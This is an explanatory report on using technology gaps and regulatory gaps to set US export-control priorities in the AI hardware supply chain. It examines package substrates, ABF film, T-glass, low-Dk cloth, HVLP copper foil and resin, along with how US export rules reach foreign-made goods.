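# Chokepoint analysis of the AI hardware supply chain: using technology gaps and regulatory gaps to set export-control priorities

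## What the analysis tries to find out

Chokepoint analysis is a method for choosing which goods to put under export control. An analyst takes a product that matters to a rival country, traces its inputs, and looks for those that the rival cannot make itself and that only a few foreign companies sell. The analyst then checks whether export rules already restrict those sales. In work on AI hardware, the rival is almost always China and the government considering controls is almost always that of the United States, although companies in Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan make much of what it would like to restrict.

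Most published work of this kind deals with advanced chips and the equipment used to make them. But a finished AI chip also needs a package substrate, the small, dense circuit board that connects it to a server's main board. Fortune (2021) reported during an earlier shortage that many of the most advanced chips cannot run without one. The substrate cannot be made without two materials that are little known outside the industry. One is ABF (Ajinomoto Build-up Film), which insulates the substrate's wiring layers. The Japanese company Ajinomoto makes nearly all of it. The other is T-glass, a glass cloth that expands very little when heated and so keeps a large substrate flat. Another Japanese company, Nittobo, makes about 90 percent of the world's T-glass, according to Tom's Hardware's *Shortages of crucial chip packaging material threatens AI accelerator supply chains*.

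Both materials were scarce in 2026. *'Insulating Film' Emerges as a New Bottleneck for AI Chips* (Song, 2026) reported that Ajinomoto's lines were running at practically full capacity and that in August the company decided to prioritize AI and other high-specification products. Its next plant should open in 2032. Some T-glass suppliers stopped quoting delivery times. Nvidia and AMD sent staff to Nittobo's headquarters to ask for better terms, and Apple's representatives met Japanese government officials to ask for a larger share of the cloth, according to Tom's Hardware's *Glass cloth could be the next great AI shortage*. Nittobo had earned just over $37 million the year before. It was still adding capacity in November, and *Nittobo's T-Glass supply crunch deepens despite 3.6-fold capacity expansion plan* (Li, 2026) gives a target of 3.6 times the fiscal 2025 level by fiscal 2029.

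Demand caused these shortages, not government action, but they show how much can depend on a single small supplier. An official who wants to slow China's production of AI chips might therefore take an interest in film and cloth. Whether that interest is justified depends on several separate facts, which the method is meant to establish one at a time.

### Dependence and the two gaps

A chokepoint is an input that a product needs, that few suppliers can make, and that buyers cannot replace quickly. *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan, 2021), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, defines chokepoints more narrowly as things that are necessary for advanced chips and, for now, available only from the United States and its allies. The broader definition is more useful for a first survey because it also covers inputs that China could deny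 to others.

Market share is the easiest part of the definition to check, but also the easiest to read too much into. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply-chain chokepoints, finds that one firm supplies about 86 percent of AI accelerators (the processors built for AI work), five firms supply 90 percent of silicon wafers, and another five supply 70 percent of the equipment for processing them. It counts all of these steps as near-chokepoints. But market shares reflect how many suppliers there are today, not how long a new one would take to emerge. Dallas (2024), writing for the Wilson Center, warns that market shares can also make policymakers overconfident about American power. Dallas argues that a chokepoint works only if the supply chain is linear, with no route around the blocked step, and if China needs the final product to achieve its aims.

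Three more terms do most of the work from here on.

Foreign dependence is the share of a country's need for an input that it can meet only from abroad. *Ajinomoto reportedly cuts ABF chip packaging film supply to China by 30%* (James, 2026) puts China's self-sufficiency in ABF below 5 percent, which implies foreign dependence above 95 percent. Import figures can overstate dependence, because a country may import a material that is cheaper abroad but that its own factories could make within months.

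The technology gap is how far a country's own producers of an input lag behind the best foreign suppliers. Analysts can measure it in years, product generations or quality of output. In 2021, Khan described China's most advanced chip production, a small amount at the "14 nm" level, as three generations and six years behind the leading "5 nm" process. For T-glass, the gap is in yield, the share of output good enough to sell. Several Chinese manufacturers have tried to make comparable cloth, but their yields have stayed too low for them to enter the market in earnest.

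The regulatory gap is the part of the trade in a chokepoint input that no export rule restricts. It doesn't depend on engineering, so an input can be extremely hard to copy and still cross borders freely. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) lists "materials and intermediates" among the parts of the semiconductor supply chain that remained open to China in August 2025.

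Setting a priority requires looking at both gaps. An analyst who looks only at technology will keep recommending controls that already exist. Thousands of goods are unrestricted, but China makes most of them perfectly well, so the lack of a control doesn't by itself make a product a priority. Each gap can be present or absent, which gives four cases.

| | Export rules already cover the trade | Export rules leave the trade open |
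|---|---|---|
| Large technology gap | Enforce. The rule denies something of value, so the remaining problem is smuggling, resale and false declarations. | Candidate for control. The rival needs the input, cannot make it, and can still buy it. |
| Small technology gap | Little leverage. The rival can turn to its own producers, and the rule mainly costs exporters their sales. | Little leverage. A new rule would deny the rival almost nothing. |

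The most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuit patterns on a chip, belong in the top left cell. Ordinary printed circuit boards, which carry the packaged chips in a server, belong in the bottom right because China is the largest producer. On the evidence so far, ABF and T-glass look like candidates for the top right, because China depends on foreign suppliers for both and US rules have largely left out materials of this sort.

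The table only identifies candidates for control. It doesn't cover who would have to agree to a control, what the control would cost the country imposing it, or how fast China would respond. An input's place in the table can also change. Tom's Hardware describes Chinese glass cloth as no match for T-glass, but it also reports that a new quartz cloth from Chinese producers has passed Nvidia's certification. A substitute like that could shrink the gap even if no one in China learns to make T-glass.

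### Leverage and exposure

The same supply-chain map can be used to find a country's leverage, meaning a rival's dependence on it, and its exposure, meaning its own dependence on the rival. If three companies hold 80 percent of a market, whether Washington has leverage or exposure depends on where those companies are. It is not always clear which of the two a report on "chokepoints" is about.

In testimony to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, McGuire (2025) focused on leverage and advised restricting the inputs to China's chip industry that the United States controls, above all chipmaking equipment and its components. McGuire's reason was that a ban on selling advanced chips to China matters only as long as China cannot make them. Khan's brief follows the same logic in arguing that if China has to keep importing chips, the United States and its allies keep a say in how China uses them.

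*No Gas, No Chips* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, also maps choke points, but those that give China power over American chipmaking. It therefore recommends more varied sourcing, second suppliers that customers have tested in advance, mineral reserves and selective investment in capacity. Export controls don't address this problem and can make it worse by inviting retaliation.

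The United States is heavily exposed to China in some less prominent parts of the supply chain. China accounts for roughly half of world production of printed circuit boards, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Chained to China* (2025), and between 2023 and 2025 it restricted exports of gallium, germanium and rare earth magnets. Exposure can be serious even where China's overall share is small, because a factory stops if it lacks a single essential input. *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that a little over 5 percent of the equipment and materials supplied to US chipmakers comes from China, but that China controls some 90 percent of the rare earths needed for semiconductors. Exposure could also grow in the materials for circuit boards. *China's AI hardware push is moving beyond GPUs* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes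 a Chinese drive into copper foil and the tiny drill bits that make holes in boards.

A country's dependence on its rival can cancel its leverage, as happened to the US in 2025. In May the US government told makers of chip design software, a field in which American firms are strong, that they would need licences to sell to China. It withdrew the requirement in July, after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare earth magnets to US firms.

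Both China and the United States depend on Japan for T-glass, which an analysis of only those two countries would miss. Nvidia and Apple have to wait for supply like other buyers. Any leverage the cloth provides belongs first to Nittobo and the Japanese government, so an American analyst who counts it as a US asset is assuming Japan's consent.

### How US export rules reach an item

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers the Export Administration Regulations. Under these regulations, a sale needs a licence if the item falls under US jurisdiction and something about the item, the buyer or the use triggers a licence requirement.

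The Commerce Control List is the best-known export-control list. Each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), a five-character code such as 3A090, which covers certain advanced chips. The first digit gives the broad category (3 is electronics) and the letter gives the type of item: A for equipment and components, B for production machinery, C for materials, D for software and E for technology. An exporter finds the entry that fits the product and checks its reasons for control against the destination country. Goods under US jurisdiction that fit no entry are classified as EAR99. Most ordinary commercial goods are in this category and usually need no licence.

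EAR99 goods usually need no licence, but two other triggers, which depend on circumstances, can require one. The Entity List names foreign companies and other organisations to which exporters may not ship without a licence. The most prominent is Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip company. End-use rules apply when the buyer intends to use the goods for certain purposes, such as making advanced chips or running a supercomputer, whether or not the buyer is on a list. An exporter might therefore need a licence to ship the same roll of film to one Chinese customer but not to another.

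All of this requires the United States to have jurisdiction over the goods. It has jurisdiction over goods located in the country and over American-made goods anywhere in the world, including when one foreign country ships them on to another. Foreign-made goods can fall under US jurisdiction in two main ways.

Under the de minimis threshold, a foreign-made item comes under US rules if controlled American content makes up more than a set share of its value. For China that share is normally 25 percent, and for some sensitive items it is zero. American parts count as controlled only if they would themselves need a licence for that destination, so a product full of American EAR99 parts can have no controlled content.

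The foreign direct product rule extends US controls to foreign goods based on how they were made. It applies to goods that are the direct product of specified American technology or software, or that come from a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. In 2020 BIS used it to cover chips that any company in the world made for Huawei with American technology, software or equipment. The rule is powerful in chipmaking because hardly any advanced factory operates without American tools. However, it is a family of rules, each limited to particular items, destinations or customers, and a product made with American equipment is covered only if it falls under one of them.

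A roll of T-glass that Nittobo weaves in Fukushima and sells to a Chinese laminate maker never enters the United States. It probably contains no controlled American parts, so the de minimis threshold does not apply. BIS wrote the foreign direct product rule for chip technologies, which are far removed from glass furnaces and looms, so that rule does not cover the cloth either unless a specific version includes it. If neither rule applies, the roll is outside US jurisdiction. It is then not even EAR99, and the Entity List and the end-use rules do not apply to it. The same reasoning applies to copper foil or a package substrate from Taiwan, although a substrate maker may use more American machinery, so each plant needs to be checked.

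That leaves the law of the country where the goods are made, and not all allied governments have the powers that Congress has given BIS. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, examines the allies' powers for this reason. Finding the right government can take some work. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) distinguishes where companies have their headquarters from where production happens, and cautions that neither alone establishes government control. Nittobo, for example, produces some of its yarn in Taiwan and expects a Taiwanese competitor to weave about a fifth of its cloth by 2027, so a Japanese rule might not cover everything sold under Nittobo's name.

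American controls on China first targeted companies. From 2018, the first Trump administration put Huawei and other Chinese firms on the Entity List. In October 2022, BIS began restricting whole technologies, namely advanced chips and the machines for making them. It tightened the thresholds a year later, after Nvidia had designed chips for China that fell just below them. In December 2024, it added high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory stacked beside an AI processor, and equipment for advanced packaging. The second Trump administration loosened some controls. It rescinded a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips in May 2025, and that August it approved sales to China of Nvidia's H20, for which it had demanded a licence earlier in the year. BIS (2026) then turned to remote access, the renting of computing power over a network. In November it announced a rule to stop customers from getting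 around the chip controls through data centres in third countries. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

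## Substrates, glass cloth, copper foil and laminates: what they do and who makes them

An AI server contains two kinds of circuit board, the large printed circuit board (PCB) and the much smaller package substrate under each processor. Both consist of stacked layers of copper wiring and insulation, with glass cloth for stiffness.

The two boards need different grades of material. A PCB starts as copper-clad laminate (CCL), which is resin-soaked glass cloth with copper foil on both faces. For the fastest signals, the cloth should be low-Dk glass, which absorbs less of a signal than ordinary glass, and the foil should be unusually smooth HVLP ("hyper very low profile") foil. A substrate also has a laminate core, but its cloth is T-glass, and its finest wiring runs through layers of ABF on either side of the core.

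Many of the market shares that analysts quote for these goods come from the Taiwan Printed Circuit Association (TPCA), an industry body, and ITRI, a Taiwanese research institute. The trade publication I-Connect007 reports their figures for materials in one article and covers package substrates in another. Its *TPCA Analyzes New Competitive Landscape of PCB Manufacturing* (2025) gives the figures for boards.

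| Input | Leading suppliers | Share of world market, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| PCBs | Chinese companies | 37.6% (forecast) |
| CCL | Taiwanese companies | 37.4% |
| Package substrates of all kinds | Taiwanese companies | 35.6% |
| Package substrates with ABF | Taiwanese companies | 41.3% |
| HVLP copper foil | Japanese companies | over 60% |
| Low-expansion glass cloth | Japanese companies | over 70% |
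| ABF | Ajinomoto alone | 97.1% |

Supply is more concentrated further from the finished server. No country's companies hold even half of the market for boards, laminates or substrates, but one company sells nearly all of the film.

TPCA assigns companies to countries by ownership, so a Taiwanese company's factory in China counts as Taiwanese. The shares therefore don't show where the goods are made. They also don't show whether the goods are scarce.

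### Printed circuit boards and laminates

The PCB in an AI server has to deliver more than 700 watts to each processor and carry data at 112 gigabits per second (Gao, 2026, *China Circuit Board Makers at the Chokepoint of the AI Race*). That takes many layers of wiring. Many server boards already have 32 to 36 layers, and the next generation of network speeds should raise that to between 40 and 50 (Yu, 2025, *Materials and Manufacturing for the AI Era*).

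Their many layers make these boards hard to produce. A factory has to align the layers, press them together and drill many small holes through the stack, and one serious fault can ruin the board. If each layer had a 99.5 percent chance of being sound, and faults occurred independently, 94 percent of 12-layer boards would work but only 82 percent of 40-layer boards. Thick boards also break drill bits and wear them out faster. Gao puts the yields of the leading Taiwanese manufacturers above 90 percent in many cases, and those of mainland Chinese competitors 10 to 15 percentage points lower on the most complex boards.

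However, many companies make PCBs. *Industry Overview* (2026), a market chapter in a Chinese board maker's draft listing document, draws on research by the consultancy CIC and reports that the ten largest producers account for 37.4 percent of world sales, and the largest for 6.9 percent. Four of the ten are headquartered in Taiwan, four in mainland China, one in Japan and one in the United States.

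China's share looks larger when counted by factory location than by ownership. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission puts roughly half of world production in China, counting all factories there regardless of owner. TPCA counts by ownership and gives Chinese companies 34.9 percent in 2024. Those companies made few of their boards abroad (their plants in Thailand contributed about 1.7 percent of their output), so most of the difference must come from foreign companies' factories in China. The location figure is the relevant measure of American exposure to a Chinese cut-off. Estimates of about 60 percent for China and 4 percent for the United States also circulate, usually without a stated source.

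Neither count is very informative about the best boards. Gao estimates that mainland China has 8.3 percent of the high-end market, against Taiwan's 34 percent, but also reports that the Shenzhen-listed company Victor Giant already mass-produces 70-layer boards. Gao doesn't say where these estimates come from, so they are only a rough guide. They suggest that China's board makers lag more in yield and experience than in basic capability.

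To make the copper-clad laminate (CCL) inside a printed circuit board, a factory soaks glass cloth in resin, partly cures the resin, stacks the sheets between copper foils and presses the stack under heat. The board maker then etches wiring into the copper. The Taiwan Printed Circuit Association (TPCA) expects world CCL sales to grow from $16.0 billion in 2025 to $21.5 billion in 2026, with both prices and volumes rising. Elite Material, a Taiwanese company, has the largest market share, at 18.9 percent.

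The ranking differs for the most demanding grades. Yu says the American company Rogers and Japan's Panasonic lead in premium high-speed materials, and that China's Shengyi is investing heavily to catch up. Gao estimates that Shengyi already has 30 percent of the Chinese market for high-speed, high-frequency laminate, at prices about 15 percent below those of Japanese rivals.

A Chinese board maker can therefore buy laminate from a large domestic supplier or from competing sellers in several other countries, so laminate as a whole is a poor candidate for a chokepoint. But laminate makers everywhere depend on a much smaller group of companies for the best glass cloth and copper foil.

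### Package substrates

The contacts on the underside of an advanced processor are roughly a tenth of a millimetre apart, while the pads on a PCB are closer to a millimetre apart. The package substrate connects the two with wiring that starts at the chip's spacing and spreads out, layer by layer, until it matches the board's.

Substrates come in two main families. Substrates based on BT, a heat-resistant resin, go mostly into phones and memory chips. ABF substrates go under large processors, including AI accelerators. TPCA puts the 2025 market at $7.0 billion for BT and $7.7 billion for ABF. South Korean companies lead in BT with a 36.4 percent share, and Taiwanese companies lead in ABF.

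Taiwanese companies lead the overall market for ABF substrates, but TPCA also reports that one Japanese company, Ibiden, holds 70 percent of the market for substrates under AI graphics processors. These figures can both be correct because ABF substrates also go into PCs, ordinary servers and network switches. The overall market is fairly competitive, while the market for AI graphics processors is close to having a single supplier. The narrower market is the better guide for a control aimed at AI chips.

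Substrates have become harder to make as AI chips have grown. A larger substrate with more layers and finer wiring takes longer to produce and has more places where a fault can occur. A new supplier must also pass qualification, in which the customer tests a new material or source before using it in production. Qualification commonly takes two to four years for a high-performance processor's substrate, so a factory that could make a good substrate today might not sell many before the end of the decade.

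Chinese manufacturers are partway through this process. CFi.CN's *AI算力爆发驱动ABF膜量价齐升 国产替代加速* (2026), which summarises a broker's report from August, says that Fastprint is producing high-end substrates in small batches and that customers are still testing Shennan Circuits' products. Gao adds that Shennan has made prototypes with wiring 10 micrometres wide and that its advanced substrates cost an estimated 18 percent less than those of Taiwanese market leaders such as Unimicron. Huawei has moved up to 30 percent of its orders for one type of substrate to mainland suppliers, but those substrates are for mobile base stations. This evidence does not show that a Chinese company can supply substrates for large AI chips in volume.

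Buyers outside China are short of substrates as well. *AI chip demand revives co-investment deals as ABF substrate capacity fills* (Wang, 2026) reports that Nvidia, AMD and the large cloud companies have reserved ABF substrate capacity through 2028 and are pressing suppliers to plan more capacity for 2029 and 2030. These contracts could make substrates hard for a Chinese chip designer to obtain even without government restrictions.

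### ABF

Ajinomoto, better known for food seasonings, first shipped ABF in 1999, and the film has been the standard insulation for fine wiring in chip packages since then. A substrate maker presses a sheet of film onto the core under vacuum and cures it with heat. A laser then opens small holes in the film, and plating deposits copper on the surface and in the holes. The maker repeats these steps with new sheets until the substrate has enough layers.

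The film is difficult to copy because it needs several properties that conflict. It has to insulate well, absorb little of the signal and expand little with heat. Adding fine silica particles to the resin reduces the expansion, but too much silica makes the film brittle and harder to drill. The surface must also hold plated copper firmly, but a rough surface, which grips best, interferes with fine wiring.

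Ajinomoto's lead comes from its close work with customers as well as its chemistry. According to the Japanese business magazine Diamond, the company develops each new film with substrate makers and chip companies, who test prototypes and send back comments. By the time a new processor reaches production, its makers have already designed the package around ABF. Sekisui Chemical, another Japanese company, entered the market in 2014 and held only about 5 percent of it at the time of Diamond's article.

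QYResearch's *ABF(味之素增材膜)* notes that Ajinomoto itself claims more than 95 percent of the market for insulating film in high-performance chips, which is consistent with TPCA's 97.1 percent. The two sources may not be fully independent, since market researchers often start from the dominant company's own figure. But Ajinomoto's profits also suggest that it dominates the market. Its margin on the film rose from 30 percent in fiscal 2018 to over 50 percent in fiscal 2025, according to Quartr's *Ajinomoto (2802) Investor update summary* (2026), which would have been hard to achieve against strong competitors.

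The film costs very little compared with the chips that depend on it. CFi.CN's August summary puts the world market in 2024 at about 4.1 billion yuan, or less than $600 million. Its later summary, *AI封装升级引爆ABF膜需求 国产替代窗口已至* (2026), puts demand that year at 14.17 million square metres. These figures imply a price of about 290 yuan, or $40, per square metre. A substrate 10 centimetres square with nine layers of film on each side would contain about $7 worth, before waste. An AI accelerator sells for tens of thousands of dollars, so its maker would pay many times that price for film rather than go without.

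The November summary forecasts that demand will reach 41.24 million square metres in 2028, almost three times the 2024 level. Ajinomoto planned to raise capacity by 50 percent by 2030, according to TrendForce (2025). If the forecast is roughly right, that plan leaves a lot of room for competitors. But the forecast comes from a broker's report that promotes Chinese makers of substitutes, and a broker promoting those companies has an obvious reason to predict a large gap.

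QYResearch reports that Sekisui's competing film works on the same production lines as ABF and that major substrate makers in Japan and Taiwan have adopted it. Having a second source makes those substrate makers less dependent on Ajinomoto. It helps China less, because Sekisui and Ajinomoto are both Japanese and a Japanese export rule could cover both.

Chinese producers are only starting to sell films of their own. According to the November summary, two films are in small-batch supply, one from Huazheng New Material and one from Lotus Holdings. Shengyi and at least one other company have films in development. The summaries don't include yields or name the chips that use these films, so it is unclear from them whether the films would work in a large AI package. James reported that Ajinomoto told customers in mainland China in August that it would cut supply, which has given Chinese substrate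 makers more reason to try the local films.

### T-glass and the problem of warping

The package substrate is soldered to both the silicon chip and the server's main board, which expand by different amounts when heated. Silicon expands by about 3 parts per million (ppm) per degree Celsius. The board expands by about 15 ppm, according to Panasonic Industry's *R-1515V* (2024), a datasheet for a substrate laminate.

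The trouble begins when the package cools after soldering. While the solder is liquid, chip and substrate can expand independently. Once it hardens, they can't. The difference in how much they would then shrink, if each were free to move, is

difference = (expansion rate of substrate − expansion rate of silicon) × fall in temperature × width

A conventional laminate expands by 9 ppm per degree and a chip by 3 ppm. When a chip 50 millimetres wide cools by 200 degrees, the laminate under it therefore shrinks by 0.06 millimetres more than the chip does (6 ppm × 200 × 50 mm). With a laminate at 4 ppm, the difference is 0.01 millimetres. Because the two layers are joined face to face, the one that shrinks more bends the other, as in the two-metal strip of a thermostat. If the package bends too far, some solder joints fail to connect and others run together.

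Warping gets much worse as packages get larger. For a given curvature, the height of the bend grows with the square of the width, so a package twice as wide bows four times as far. Chip companies have made AI packages larger with each generation. In I-Connect007's *AI Reshapes the Industry Landscape* (2026), TPCA cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that warping and thermal stress are the central bottlenecks in packaging Nvidia's recent chips.

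Glass cloth restrains the resin around it, which would expand far more by itself. T-glass does this better than ordinary "E-glass" because it expands by only 2.8 ppm per degree. According to Panasonic Industry's *Low CTE IC substrate materials Designed to Improve Reliability*, its laminate expands by 7 ppm per degree with ordinary cloth and by 3 to 5 with low-expansion cloth. Panasonic advertises the low-expansion version for its low warpage, which it measured on a package 35 millimetres wide, far smaller than an AI accelerator's.

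The glass is hard to make. It contains more silica and alumina than E-glass and melts at a higher temperature. The manufacturer has to draw it into very fine filaments without bubbles or breaks, then weave them into an even cloth. Nittobo has worked on such glass for decades.

Estimates of Nittobo's share vary with the product covered, so they don't contradict each other. The 90 percent figure, which TrendForce's *Glass Fiber Cloth* (2026) also gives, covers only T-glass, Nittobo's own name for its low-expansion glass. TPCA's figure of over 70 percent covers all Japanese suppliers of low-expansion cloth. In Washinmura's *Taiwan Glass to Expand High-End Fiberglass Fabric Capacity* (2026), the chairman of Taiwan Glass, a competitor, put Nittobo's share of high-end glass cloth in general at over 50 percent. For assessing whether China could do without Nittobo, the relevant market is all low-expansion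 cloth that would pass qualification, whatever its name, and Nittobo's share of that market is probably below 90 percent.

New suppliers are also arriving. Asahi Kasei, another Japanese company, announced its entry into cloth for AI chip substrates in April 2026, according to DIGITIMES, and Taiwan Glass is adding capacity for both low-expansion and low-Dk cloth. Nittobo has chosen not to raise prices as far as the shortage would allow. It told investors in August that it had largely completed its price increases for T-glass and planned no more, TrendForce reported. An earlier report attributed this to a wish to keep prices stable while it expands and strengthens its position. Lower prices also make the market less attractive to newcomers.

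Nittobo and its Japanese peers have traditionally sold only to companies that don't deal with Chinese manufacturers such as Huawei and ZTE, which encouraged Chinese competitors to enter the market, Tom's Hardware reports. Low yields have held these competitors back so far. According to TrendForce's *Nittobo Reportedly Plans 2028 Next-Gen T-Glass* (2026), Nittobo plans a new version of T-glass for as early as 2028 that expands by only 2.0 ppm per degree, so a Chinese producer that matched today's cloth by then would still be a generation behind.

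Several companies are developing substrates with a core of solid glass, which could remove the need for woven cloth. Solid glass is stiff and very flat, and it expands at nearly the same rate as silicon. TPCA says the technology is still being validated and that its unsolved problems include brittleness and coating the holes through the glass with metal. Glass cores may eventually make T-glass less important, but they can't relieve the present shortage, which the chairman of Taiwan Glass expects to last until the end of 2027.

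### Low-Dk glass cloth

The cloth in a server's main board has a different job. A signal travelling along a copper trace creates an electric field in the surrounding laminate, and the laminate turns some of the signal's energy into heat. Two properties determine how much. The dielectric constant (Dk) describes how strongly the material responds to the field, and the loss factor (Df) describes how much of the energy it absorbs. The loss in decibels over a given distance is proportional to

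frequency × √Dk × Df

Signal loss in a laminate's insulation hardly matters at low frequencies. At 28 gigahertz, this loss leaves a signal with about 3 percent of its power after 30 centimetres of a middling laminate, with a dielectric constant (Dk) of 4 and a dissipation factor (Df) of 0.01. In a very good laminate, with a Dk of 3 and a Df of 0.002, about 54 percent remains. Ordinary glass has a higher dielectric constant than the resin around it, so laminate makers must change both the glass and the resin to reach the better figures.

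T-glass and low-Dk cloth need separate entries in a supply-chain analysis, although press reports sometimes treat them as the same thing. TrendForce, for example, lists T-glass among the low-Dk fabrics. T-glass keeps a substrate flat, but on Panasonic's measurements it does almost nothing to reduce signal loss. Panasonic's laminate with low-expansion cloth has a Dk of 4.4 and a Df of 0.016, against 4.6 and 0.015 for the version with ordinary cloth.

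Nittobo also leads in low-Dk glass cloth, though by a smaller margin. TrendForce puts its share of "NER-glass", one low-Dk type, at 60 to 70 percent. According to Yu, Nittobo, the American company AGY and Taiwan Glass control most of the low-Dk supply, so it is spread over three countries. Mainland Chinese suppliers are adding capacity quickly, and TPCA reports that Taiwanese laminate makers are working on quartz cloth as a successor.

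Nvidia's newest systems explain much of the recent demand for high-end cloth. TrendForce says the substrate under Nvidia's Rubin processor is larger than the previous one and has more layers. The racks also replace many internal cables with large circuit boards, which need cloth too. TrendForce did not expect Nittobo to start up new capacity before mid-2027.

### HVLP copper foil

Low-loss insulation is of limited use if the copper wastes the signal. A direct current flows through the whole thickness of a wire, but an alternating current crowds towards the surface, and the higher the frequency, the thinner the layer that carries it. Engineers measure this layer by its skin depth, the depth at which the current has fallen to about 37 percent of its strength at the surface:

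depth = √(resistivity / (π × frequency × permeability))

A line that carries 112 gigabits per second usually sends two bits with each pulse, or 56 billion pulses per second. The fastest alternation these pulses can produce is half that rate, 28 gigahertz. Copper has a resistivity of about 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ ohm-metres and a permeability of about 1.26 × 10⁻⁶ henries per metre. At 28 gigahertz, the denominator is about 1.1 × 10⁵ and the fraction is about 1.5 × 10⁻¹³ square metres. Its square root, the depth, is about 0.4 micrometres. At 1 gigahertz, the depth would be 2 micrometres.

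Foil makers normally roughen copper so that it grips the resin. Bumps much smaller than the skin depth barely affect the current, but if they are as large as the skin depth or larger, the current follows a longer path over the surface and loses more energy. Hammerstad's formula, a standard approximation, gives an extra loss of about 60 percent when the root-mean-square roughness equals the skin depth, and at most 100 percent however rough the foil is.

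TPCA reports that HVLP4, the best grade in wide demand, has a roughness of about 0.5 micrometres. This is close to the skin depth at 28 gigahertz, but it is a peak-to-valley height, which is several times the root-mean-square value. HVLP4 should therefore add little loss at that frequency. At double the data rate, with the same two bits per pulse, the skin depth shrinks to 0.28 micrometres, and the foil will need to be smoother still.

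Smooth foil is difficult to produce because resin does not grip a smooth surface well. Manufacturers have to use chemical treatments to bond the copper to the resin instead, and the bond has to survive soldering heat and years of use. They also have to keep the surface uniform over long rolls.

Japanese suppliers account for more than 60 percent of HVLP foil, and Taiwan's Co-Tech ranks among the top three suppliers with 10.3 percent. TPCA doesn't give separate shares for HVLP4, where the Japanese position may be stronger. According to Gao, who doesn't specify the grade, China's Defu Technology already supplies high-performance foil that goes into Nvidia's servers. If so, at least one Chinese producer has passed a very demanding customer's tests.

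Copper foil is also scarce, and the 2026 shortfall in the top grades is often put at about 40 percent. Gao gives this figure without a source and words it confusingly, saying that the "deficit" exceeds demand by 40 percent. This most naturally means that demand exceeds supply by 40 percent, which would leave about 29 percent of orders unfilled. It could also mean that 40 percent of orders go unfilled, in which case demand exceeds supply by 67 percent. We cannot tell which is right without the original estimate.

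Even a reliable figure for the shortage would not show that foil is a chokepoint. World capacity for HVLP foil grew by 48 percent in 2025, to 23,400 tonnes, but demand grew faster. The resulting shortage affects American and Chinese customers alike, and it may weaken current suppliers' hold on them by giving them a reason to test new suppliers. TPCA reports that brand-name customers are now bringing in second suppliers. The case for treating ABF as a chokepoint is stronger, because Ajinomoto would still make nearly all of it if demand fell. Foil supply, by contrast, has been expanding quickly, and a Chinese company may already be one of the suppliers.

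### Resin

Resin fills the space between the glass fibres and bonds the layers of a board together. Cheap boards use epoxy. For high-speed boards, laminate makers use resins that absorb less of the signal, such as PTFE, the material that coats non-stick pans. PTFE is soft and bonds poorly to copper, so boards made with it are harder to manufacture.

TPCA puts the Japanese share of BT materials, which go into the substrates of phones and memory chips, above 70 percent, but gives no market shares for the resins in high-speed laminates. Yu reports that Chinese suppliers are working hard to produce advanced resins domestically, but gives no measure of their progress. Several companies are also bringing new insulating films to market as alternatives to ABF. Electronics360's *Packaging materials may be the next AI roadblock* (2026) lists products from Thintronics, Precision Circuit Technologies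 and others, and notes that substrate makers could adapt existing plating processes to use them. The new films would still have to pass qualification.

Better resin can also make up for some of the missing T-glass. Panasonic's conventional laminate expands by 8 to 10 ppm per degree with ordinary glass cloth. Its newer laminate, which uses a different resin with the same kind of cloth, expands by 7 ppm, a reduction of 1 to 3 ppm. Another product, in Ipros' *Printed circuit board material for semiconductor package substrates CS-3305A*, reaches 6 ppm with ordinary glass, which is still about twice the expansion of silicon. That might be low enough for small packages, and using ordinary glass in them would leave more T-glass for large ones.

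## How analysts trace the supply chain

Nittobo's glass cloth goes into several other companies' products before it reaches an AI server. The server's buyer doesn't order the cloth directly, so an analyst has to work backwards from the server through each tier of suppliers to find Nittobo.

### From the server to the glass furnace

The analyst first chooses an end product, which limits what the supply-chain map can contain. *Introduction to AI chip making in China* (Grunewald and Phenicie, 2023) distinguishes AI chips, the accelerators built around them, and servers, which typically hold four to eight accelerators along with a central processor, memory, networking, storage and cooling. A map that starts from the chip includes lithography machines and silicon wafers but leaves out the server's main board and the low-Dk cloth and HVLP foil in it. Customers usually buy whole servers, so the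 server is the better starting point for estimating how much computing power China can obtain.

The next step is to break the product into parts and list what each part requires. Inputs include materials, which production uses up, and tools, which last. For PCBs, *David Schild Testimony* (Schild, 2025) lists laminates, copper foil, resin and prepreg (resin-soaked glass cloth that bonds the layers of a board together). It also lists production steps, including laser drilling, imaging, etching, electroplating and lamination. An analyst needs both lists, because a factory can't make boards without drills and etching chemicals, which aren't part of the finished board.

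The analyst then names the companies that sell each input and the countries they come from, treats each input as a product in its own right, and starts again. One branch of the map looks like this:

| Product | Main inputs | Suppliers of the product include |
|---|---|---|
| AI server | Accelerators, central processor, main board, cooling | Nvidia (US) |
| Accelerator | Processor chip, high-bandwidth memory, package substrate | Nvidia, AMD (US) |
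| Package substrate | Laminate core, ABF, copper | Ibiden (Japan), Unimicron (Taiwan) |
| Laminate core | T-glass, resin, copper foil | Panasonic (Japan) |
| T-glass | Glass yarn | Nittobo (Japan) |
| Glass yarn | Silica, alumina | Nittobo, partly in Taiwan |

A full map has far more branches. If every item had ten inputs, the fourth round alone would add 10,000 entries, so analysts have to stop somewhere. Stopping wherever a market looks competitive, on the grounds that buyers can go to another seller, can miss a chokepoint further up the chain. The laminate market is fairly competitive, for example, but an analyst who stopped there would never reach T-glass.

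Price isn't a good stopping rule either. A 2021 survey of the semiconductor supply chain by Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) lists high cost among the features that make a chokepoint robust, but ABF is a strong chokepoint candidate despite its low price. A safer rule is to stop only at ordinary goods that many countries, including the rival, already produce for many industries. This rule leaves more branches to trace than a small team can research, and in practice a map often ends where the data run out.

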